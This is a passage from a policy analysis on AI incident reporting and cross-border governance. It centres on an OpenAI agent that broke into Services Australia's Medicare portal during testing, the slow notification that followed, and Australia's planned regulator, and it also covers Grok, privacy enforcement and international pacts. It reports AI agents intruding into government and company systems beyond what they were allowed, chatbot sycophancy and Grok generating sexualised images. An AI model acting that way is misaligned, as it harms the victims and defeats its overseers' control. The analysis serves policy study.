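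Services Australia did not notice the intrusion, and Albanese said investigators would look into why. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) had warned the agency about its cybersecurity in a 2024 audit and made ten recommendations, all of which the agency accepted. GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024) reported that the auditors found the agency's arrangements for managing incidents only "partly effective". But the audit focused mainly on response and recovery, so it doesn't explain why the agency missed this intrusion.

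OpenAI found the breach in August, while reviewing what it described as billions of agent test and training runs. It emailed Services Australia at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September. The email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public.

| Interval | Australian dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 days |
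| Internal record to OpenAI's email | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days |
| Email to the agency's staff seeing it | 10 to 11 September | About 36 hours |
| Email to the Prime Minister's office hearing of it | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |
| Email to public announcement | 10 to 24 September | 14 days |

The delay was 83 days, with both dates in the same time zone. Press reports usually give it as 84 because they count from the Californian date of the intrusion to the Australian date of the email.

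OpenAI attributed the 29 days between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, since a false alarm would have wasted the agency's time, but the company could have sent a short warning in August and the details later. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in early September, but the government received no formal notice until about a week later.

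A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. If Australia had given developers 72 hours from the moment they learn of an incident, as Brazil gives its courts, OpenAI would have had to report by about 15 August, 26 days sooner than it did but still 57 days after the intrusion. To shorten the time between an intrusion and its discovery, a law would have to make developers monitor what their agents do on the internet during tests, or at least review the records within a fixed time, because a reporting rule alone rewards companies that don't look hard for incidents.

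Where the report goes also matters. Services Australia has a security centre that works around the clock, but the email went to an inbox that staff checked once a day. Albanese called this way of notifying the government unacceptable. In OpenAI's defence, the agency had set up the address for people who find weaknesses in its systems, but it was a poor place to report that the company's own software had already used one. A rule can prevent this confusion by naming a contact who is always on duty and must pass the report on.

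No one outside OpenAI could connect this breach with others. In July the company had admitted that its agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models, and a week before the Medicare announcement it disclosed six further cases of misbehaving agents. Each victim could see only its own servers. Schwab and colleagues found no body in their sample responsible for combining such reports, and every reporting duty they found covers only matters under the reporting organisation's own control. An Australian office that received reports from all developers could at least have asked whether the agents that entered one site had tried others.

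### Whether any Australian rule applied

OpenAI seems to have had no legal duty to tell Australia anything. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament in October that they could choose whether to notify, according to a Reuters report in Hong Kong's The Standard, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

Australia's Cyber Security Act 2024 does require businesses to report ransomware incidents and payments, a duty the Department of Home Affairs describes as "no fault, no liability". But the agent demanded no ransom. Rules on data breaches generally apply only when personal data is involved, and OpenAI says the agent took none. The portal also kept working, so a rule about interrupted services would not have applied. The incident therefore met none of the older conditions for reporting, as was also true of the bank's chatbot that gave advice on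 a nerve agent.

It is less clear whether anyone committed a crime. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reported that the agent had broken no current law. Arab 48's *اختراق نفّذه وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يدفع أستراليا إلى تشديد قواعد السلامة* (2026), which drew on the Associated Press, described the question as unresolved, and that seems more accurate. Australian law prohibits breaking into computers, and Marles said in September that the incident "definitely does raise questions" about whether someone had broken that law. The difficulty is that criminal courts normally consider what a person meant to do, and OpenAI said its models took actions that it did not intend. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, later argued that nobody should be able to plead that they "did not know the computer was loaded".

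No court has had the chance to decide. The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime. The victim was a government agency, so the government could have made that report itself, and better law would not have fixed its failure to do so.

### What Australia plans to change

The incident soon had political consequences. White reported in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee in early October and described new internal measures against rogue agents. Both OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents. They said so under pressure, and welcoming a law in principle doesn't commit them to anything.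 Still, their response suggests that reporting is one of the easier things to ask of a frontier developer, even for a country with no lab of its own.

On 10 November, Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review and announced plans for an AI safety regulator with powers to impose "significant penalties". Under the plan, as Arab 48 summarises it, developers would have six duties:

- protect their models during development and use;
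- identify and manage serious risks;
- allow independent safety and security evaluations;
- notify the authorities quickly of incidents;
- publish their safety and governance frameworks;
- keep up with standards as these change.

The country's AI Safety Institute would supply the technical expertise. The institute has so far only been able to measure models, but if parliament agrees, it would work alongside a body that can punish their developers.

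The reporting duty is still mostly undecided. Albanese told reporters that the recommendations included mandatory reporting by AI companies, but Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a blog post that quotes the text, gives the third recommendation as "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The government has not said how many days a company would have to report or how large the penalties would be. One of the proposed triggers, "misaligned behaviour", could cover both an agent that hacks a ministry and one that ignores a formatting instruction. National standards due by the end of 2026 are supposed to settle how companies notify the government. The bill is planned for 2027, and until then none of the four parts is in force.

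Two of the ideas look promising. Companies that report on time are expected to get some protection from penalties, which would keep the advantage of the Indian approach while leaving companies that stay silent exposed to penalties. The government is also considering an offence of failing to prevent serious misconduct by an AI system. For this kind of offence, prosecutors normally don't have to prove that anybody in the company wanted the harm, and the company defends itself by showing that it took reasonable precautions. That would deal with the problem of intent, but courts would have to decide what precautions are reasonable for an agent whose own developer cannot fully predict it, and they would have little existing practice to draw on.

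OpenAI is not expected to face a penalty for the Medicare breach. The government has released the review's recommendations but not the full review. Services Australia, whose staff took 36 hours to see the email, was one of the agencies that took part in the review. The public knows about the delays inside the government largely because a senator, Fatima Payman, requested the documents. Mandatory reporting by companies wouldn't have revealed those delays, so the new law should also set deadlines for the agencies that receive the reports.

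### Grok and a harm that everyone could see

Regulators had no trouble discovering that Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was producing sexualised images of real people. In late December 2025, users found that they could upload photographs of people and have Grok digitally undress them. Geopolitical Monitor (2026), in a February opinion piece, puts the output at thousands of sexualised images an hour, some of them of minors. Many appeared on X, the social network connected to Grok, where anyone could see them.

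Governments responded within days. Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok. In Britain, Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act, opened an investigation, and ministers sped up the enforcement of new laws. France widened an existing inquiry. India demanded reports on compliance, and in Brazil there were calls for a nationwide suspension. The European Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents, which makes a later case possible but imposes no penalty. Geopolitical Monitor's account of these first weeks mentions no fine.

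Most of these governments could act fast because they already had laws they could use. Schwab and colleagues found that bans on AI are most common where existing criminal law or online safety rules could be used to impose them, and sexual images of children are illegal almost everywhere.

xAI's answer was that it would comply "in jurisdictions where it is illegal". Geopolitical Monitor treats this as proof that the response failed, because the company did the minimum in each country and no government could act for the others. For a single government the same sentence is more encouraging. It implies that a domestic prohibition can change what a foreign company offers within that country's borders, and that a country without one should expect nothing. How well xAI kept its word is another matter, and a statement from the company is not evidence that the images stopped.

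The episode also weakens one argument for the Brussels effect, that a company would be too embarrassed to switch off a filter where the law doesn't require one. xAI was not too embarrassed to announce that it would comply only where the law obliged it to.

### Data protection authorities that used a copied law

Privacy law has a longer record of what happens when countries adopt foreign rules. Brazil, Nigeria and Kenya have data protection laws that borrow heavily from the EU's GDPR, and authorities in all three have used privacy rules against large foreign technology companies.

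Brazil's case is the closest to AI safety. On 2 July 2024 the national data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train generative AI, and set a fine of 50,000 reais for each day it failed to comply. The ANPD lifted the suspension on 30 August, after Meta agreed to inform its users, make it easier for them to object, and leave out the data of under-18s for the time being. The fine was tiny for a company of Meta's size, but the order had force because Meta could not go ahead with its plans in one of its largest markets until it had satisfied the regulator. This is also one of the few cases in which a country without a frontier lab affected how a foreign company trained a model, although the ANPD was protecting privacy and did not examine what the model could do.

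Nigeria imposed much larger sums. In July 2024 its competition and consumer commission fined Meta US$220 million over WhatsApp's treatment of Nigerian users' data, after investigating for more than three years with the data protection commission. A tribunal upheld the fine in April 2025. The data protection commission had separately fined Meta US$32.8 million in February 2025 over behavioural advertising, and later settled that dispute with the company. Neither case was about AI, but they show that an African regulator can defend a very large fine against an American company in a domestic tribunal, which the existence of a high maximum penalty in law does not show.

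In August 2023, Kenya's government suspended Worldcoin, a project co-founded by Altman that gave people cryptocurrency in exchange for iris scans. In May 2025, after civil-society organisations had sued, the High Court ruled that the project had collected Kenyans' biometric data unlawfully and gave it seven days to delete the data under the data commissioner's supervision. The suspension stopped the scanning within days, but people who had already given their data waited almost two years for the deletion order.

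Other authorities have achieved much less. Kimumwe describes African data protection regulators that lack a clear source of funds and answer to political appointees instead of parliament. Such a regulator may hesitate to investigate a company that a minister is courting, and will find it even harder to investigate the ministry itself. Kimumwe sees the same weaknesses in the AI bodies that African governments are now proposing.

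Money and independence therefore explain some of the difference, but in the three successful cases the authorities could also see what the companies were doing, which AI regulators often won't be able to do. Meta had published the privacy policy that the ANPD objected to, WhatsApp had announced its terms to every user, and Kenyans queued in public to have their eyes scanned. Grok's images were visible too. In each case, people also had a reason to complain, and the company wanted to keep its service running in the country, so an order to stop hurt it more than a modest fine would have.

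The Medicare breach came to light only when OpenAI sent its email. A copied privacy law and a determined regulator would not have revealed it. A country that wants to hear of the next breach needs a complete reporting duty, a requirement that developers check what their agents have done, and better monitoring of its own servers. It can begin with the servers, since that needs no cooperation from developers in California. According to Burke, the time between the discovery of a software weakness and its exploitation has fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. If that is even roughly right, a government that checks its security inbox once a day may read about a weakness after an attacker has used it.

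## Sharing the work between countries

A government can monitor its own servers without help, but that shows it only the attacks on those servers. No public authority could have connected the Medicare breach with the one at Hugging Face. Countries that share incident reports could spot such links sooner, and small countries would benefit most.

Suppose a fault in a medical chatbot causes one serious incident a year for every five million users, and officials suspect a common cause once they have seen two cases. A country with two million users can expect 0.4 cases a year, while ten such countries together can expect four. If the cases are independent and *m* is the expected number, the chance of seeing at least two in a year is:

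1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m)

This comes to about 6 per cent for one country alone and 91 per cent for the ten together.

### What countries can pool

Incident reports are only one of the things that governments could share:

| What to share | Law needed | Main cost | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | A domestic reporting duty, and permission to pass reports abroad | A few staff to receive and compare reports | Countries define incidents differently |
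| Model tests | A clause that lets an authority rely on a foreign result | Testers, and local retests where language or use matters | Developers choose which institutes get access |
| Trained staff | An agreement on secondments | Salaries | Specialists leave for better pay |
| Bargaining with developers | None, though a public joint position helps | Officials' time | One government makes a separate deal |
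| A regional regulator | A treaty or regional statute that transfers powers | A permanent budget | Governments want to keep their powers |

Sharing incident reports depends more on legislation than on funding. Half of the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped have no reporting duty, so they have little to share. Governments also need a common definition of an incident. Participants in a July 2026 discussion summarised by Brookings noted that New York and California had coordinated their definitions, because reports that follow different methods are hard to compare. The OECD also has a classification of incidents. A country drafting a reporting duty could adopt an existing definition at no cost, and developers would be more likely to comply if they already used it elsewhere.

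Specialists are expensive, and many leave. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) cites an estimate that 42 per cent of top-tier AI research talent moves abroad. "Global Majority" refers to countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania that have experienced economic marginalisation. A shared team could offer better pay than one ministry can. If ten countries each contributed US$150,000 a year, they could employ 15 specialists at US$100,000 each. Each country's contribution would be a quarter of the cost of the 20-person unit imagined earlier for Kenya or Rwanda. Every country would still need its own inspectors, because a visiting specialist has no power to enter a local hospital.

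Governments can bargain jointly without a treaty, but each has to refuse a separate deal, which is hard when it fears losing access to the product. According to Brookings, many members of the American-led Pax Silica partnership want reassurance about access to American frontier models, after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. Governments may also have limited their own options. Malaysia, for example, might have to consult the United States under its trade agreement before joining its neighbours in a pact on AI testing.

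A regional regulator requires more from its members than other ways of sharing the work. The EU's 27 states share an AI Office, and EU regulations apply to companies directly, without a national law in each state. Neither the African Union (AU) nor the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has a legislature that can pass such regulations. Their members would first have to agree a treaty or pass matching laws, so they should probably leave a shared regulator until last.

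### The network of evaluation bodies

Governments already share some testing work through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which they founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. Members develop ways to measure what AI systems do but don't decide whether a system is safe enough to release.

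The network's main output, besides the multilingual joint tests, is its first guidance document on best practice, which members completed in July 2026 when they met in Seoul alongside a machine-learning conference. They also discussed the difficulties of evaluating AI agents and showed one another their tools, including a new engineering playbook from the British institute.

A country outside the network can download the guidance and the playbook, run the free testing software, and translate a published set of prompts into its own languages. But it can't freely access unreleased models, because developers grant that access through agreements with particular institutes. Brookings reports, for example, that the American institute announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and had earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. Other members presumably have to negotiate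 their own.

Kenya is the only African member, and no Latin American or South Asian country belongs. Schwab and colleagues found no public body in Kenya that evaluates AI models, while India and Switzerland have such bodies but are not members. Kenya still took part in the first joint test, which included Swahili. So a country with little testing capacity can contribute speakers and local knowledge while learning the methods. This seems a good reason to admit more countries like Kenya, but it also means that membership is very weak evidence that a country can test AI models.

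### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN's scientific panel has a much wider membership, with 40 experts from all five UN regions. Bengio chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa. According to Brookings, the panel's first report, presented in Geneva in July 2026, estimated that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, leaving about 10 per cent for all other countries. The panel found that AI agents' capacity to carry out software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. It also documented links between severe mental health harms and sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with their users.

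The *International AI Safety Report* makes no policy recommendations, and the panel's co-chairs also declined to make any, saying that recommendations would politicise the evidence. One of the panel's planned briefs should be more directly useful because it will examine how well different AI governance instruments work. Much of the existing evidence on this consists of counts of legal provisions and the opinions of a few experts.

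More than 1,500 written submissions preceded the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where the panel presented the report. In these, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The two priorities overlap, since a ministry without testers can't do much about safety. But "capacity-building" can also mean data centres and coding courses, so a government that asks for it should say whether it wants inspectors.

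Neither the Dialogue nor the panel can impose duties on companies, but several participants in the July discussion saw the Dialogue as the first real chance for governments in the Global South to influence international AI governance. Others found it abstract. The Dialogue may not have long to improve, because the General Assembly gave the panel a three-year remit but has so far authorised only one more Dialogue session, in New York in May 2027.

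### The Finnish-Norwegian call

Finland and Norway want an institution that could do more, and on 21 September 2026 their leaders, President Alexander Stubb and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint appeal. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 signatories: the president of the European Commission and 21 leaders and ministers from 20 countries, including Stubb and Støre. Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates are among the 20, none of which has a frontier developer. Some press counts are higher, such as the 22 countries in DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul* (2026), which apparently counted each signature as a country.

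The call asks companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". It asks governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure countries in all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. It also asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

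The call should have addressed its first request to governments rather than companies. Companies can promise to test their models, but only a law can make testing mandatory, and the signatories lead governments that can propose such laws. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* points out that the call creates no agency, sets no thresholds and imposes no testing. Governments would have to negotiate all of that later.

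Støre has compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) (Anews, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026). IAEA inspectors can check nuclear material because states have agreed to admit them. AI inspectors would mostly need to visit American and Chinese companies, and neither the United States nor China signed. A day after the launch, President Trump told the General Assembly that his country rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026).

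Without American and Chinese consent, the institution could still set standards for countries that wanted them and convene governments after an incident, but it could not verify what developers told it. Stubb seems aware of the difficulty. He said he would personally prefer something like the IAEA within the UN, but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody rejected the idea merely because of its link to the UN. According to DCNews, citing an interview with Politico, Støre hoped the G7, and the G20 under the UK's forthcoming presidency, would take up the subject because those groups are more focused than the UN.

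### The Paris Call

No institution had followed by mid-November, but some of the same governments had brought companies into a related agreement. On 9 November, France launched the Paris Call for AI safety and security. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere) signed it. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also names Japan as an endorser. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign, although AWP's *KI-Risiken* reported that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the launch meeting, as did a representative of Sierra Leone.

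The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, warn others early about serious incidents, and be able to shut their systems down. The signatories also plan a public repository of risk assessments in a standard format, so that readers can compare models. Ministries with few specialists could find this shared service valuable, and it resembles the common reporting format that Christoph wants the EU's AI Office to set. But the repository will hold only non-sensitive information. A developer could easily regard the results of a test on biological weapons as sensitive, sometimes with good reason, so governments would need a separate, confidential way to share them.

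The agreement is non-binding, and the French presidency specified no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI*. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French campaign group CeSIA said the agreement lacked enforcement power. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the content but that the agreement would never work without regulators to follow it up.

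His objection is hard to answer when a government signs the Paris Call and does nothing more. The Call may still be of some use to a government that later legislates, because a company that has publicly promised early warnings will find it awkward to argue that a legal duty to give them is unreasonable. However, the companies that most need persuading may not have signed it.

Two countries can also make narrower arrangements. On 12 November, British and Norwegian ministers agreed to explore closer cooperation between the UK's AI Security Institute and AI Norway. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* mentions best practice in testing and the exchange of knowledge about what advanced systems can do. The ministers committed only to explore cooperation, but the statement names the institutes and the ministries that will coordinate the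 work. Norway is not on the evaluation network's list of members, so this agreement may give it some of what members get from one another.

### Whether treaties bind in practice

Governments that want firmer commitments from each other usually turn to a treaty. The AU's Malabo Convention on cyber security and data protection is a discouraging precedent. It took nine years to get the 15 ratifications it needed from the AU's 55 members. According to Kimumwe's figures, at least 24 African countries protect personal data domestically but have not joined the convention.

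This suggests that African governments didn't need the treaty in order to legislate. But they can't easily secure cooperation across borders on their own, for example when the authority in one country needs evidence held in another. An AI treaty would be worth the trouble mainly for that cooperation. Research on human rights treaties is consistent with this, since ratification did little by itself and helped mostly where people could use the text against their own government. Few individuals could use a treaty about tests on unreleased models, so it would have to give authorities tasks to carry out.

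A slow treaty could also be out of date before it entered into force if it defined dangerous capabilities in its main text. At the growth rate the UN panel estimates, agents' capacity would increase by a factor of between 35 and 500 in three years, though the trend may not last. Drafters can reduce the problem by putting technical thresholds in an annex that members can amend without ratifying the whole treaty again.

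The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention is legally binding on states that ratify it and enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council members. It requires parties to ensure that AI use is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its main duties cover public authorities and private firms acting for them. For other companies, each party may choose to apply the convention's obligations or take "other appropriate measures". A government could therefore ratify it without placing any new duty on a frontier developer.

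No African state took part in the drafting, although eleven countries from outside the Council did, including Japan, Mexico and the United States. An African government can join only after the convention is in force, and only if all existing parties agree to invite it. Okolo and Raji warn more generally that international AI frameworks are gaining influence while most Global Majority countries have no part in them, which could widen existing inequalities.

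### African and Southeast Asian strategies

Okolo and Raji see national and regional strategies as a possible remedy. The AU adopted its Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy in July 2024, and by July 2025, 13 African countries had an AI strategy or a draft policy. The continental strategy reflects local concerns. It sorts risks into four categories: environmental risks, such as electronic waste and data centres that threaten water supplies; system-level risks, such as bias; structural risks, such as unemployment; and risks to African values, including the loss of indigenous knowledge. The EU's risk tiers have no equivalent of the last category.

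But none of the categories, as Okolo and Raji describe them, clearly covers a model that helps a novice make a biological weapon. The strategy also creates no duties or shared service. Okolo and Raji call it non-binding guidance that lays the foundation for a binding regional instrument, which is optimistic given how long the Malabo Convention took. ASEAN's guide to AI governance and ethics, also from 2024, is voluntary too.

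A regional strategy may still help governments take a common position to international negotiations. That would give African states more influence than 55 separate statements, but only if they had a seat at the negotiations. Governments could start the practical work with something smaller than a regional regulator, such as one team that tests chatbots in Swahili for the countries where people speak it. The team would need a host institution and a few years of salaries, but no new treaty.

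### Rival groups and separate issues

China has been building a different forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Speakers at the discussion that Brookings summarised said it was more about optics than clear commitments, and noted that it had no Western and few African participants. They thought China had helped other countries build capacity more through the open models its companies release than through diplomacy. The speakers met under a rule of anonymity at a forum of mainly Western institutions, so their judgement is not neutral, though their criticism about optics would also apply to several Western declarations.

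Some participants feared that the Chinese organisation and Pax Silica would together push countries to choose a side. A country without frontier labs has good reason to resist, because its people may use both American and Chinese models and it needs warnings about both.

Countries may avoid some of the conflict by cooperating on one issue at a time. Participants doubted that the UN could produce much of substance unless the United States and China cooperated on specific issues, such as responding to incidents with open-weight models and reporting systemic risks in finance. One speaker thought the UN would do best to coordinate existing institutions. Financial supervisors, for instance, already regulate the banks that would report systemic risks. An agreement among these supervisors could start sooner than a general AI treaty, although it would not cover biological weapons.

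### When cooperation is for show

Shared arrangements give governments a new way to avoid acting. A ministry can say that the regional body is responsible for testing, while the regional body says that it depends on its members. Kenya belongs to the evaluation network and did real work in the joint tests. Its president also signed the Finnish-Norwegian call, but signing has required nothing of the country so far, and the ICT ministry's budget this year has no money specifically for AI regulation.

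In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argued that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He said the EU and the US government could already hold developers to account by enforcing European legislation and existing laws against computer hacking. His criticism applies strongly to the European Commission, whose president signed the leaders' call for strict control of advanced AI a few weeks after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. It applies less to Moldova, which also signed but has no comparable law or market.

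The call, which endorsed "shared reporting of serious safety incidents", appeared with Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's name on it two days after his office learned of the Medicare breach and three days before the public did. A few days' delay while officials check the facts is defensible, but it shows how little the call required of him. His government has since promised a regulator and a reporting law, probably more because of the breach than the call.

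An arrangement that works would leave records that outsiders could check, such as how much members have paid in, how many incident reports one authority passed to another, and decisions in which a regulator relied on a foreign test. Australia's planned bill will be an early opportunity to create such records. If it allows the new regulator to share developers' reports with authorities abroad, countries without a reporting law could receive warnings that they have no power to demand.
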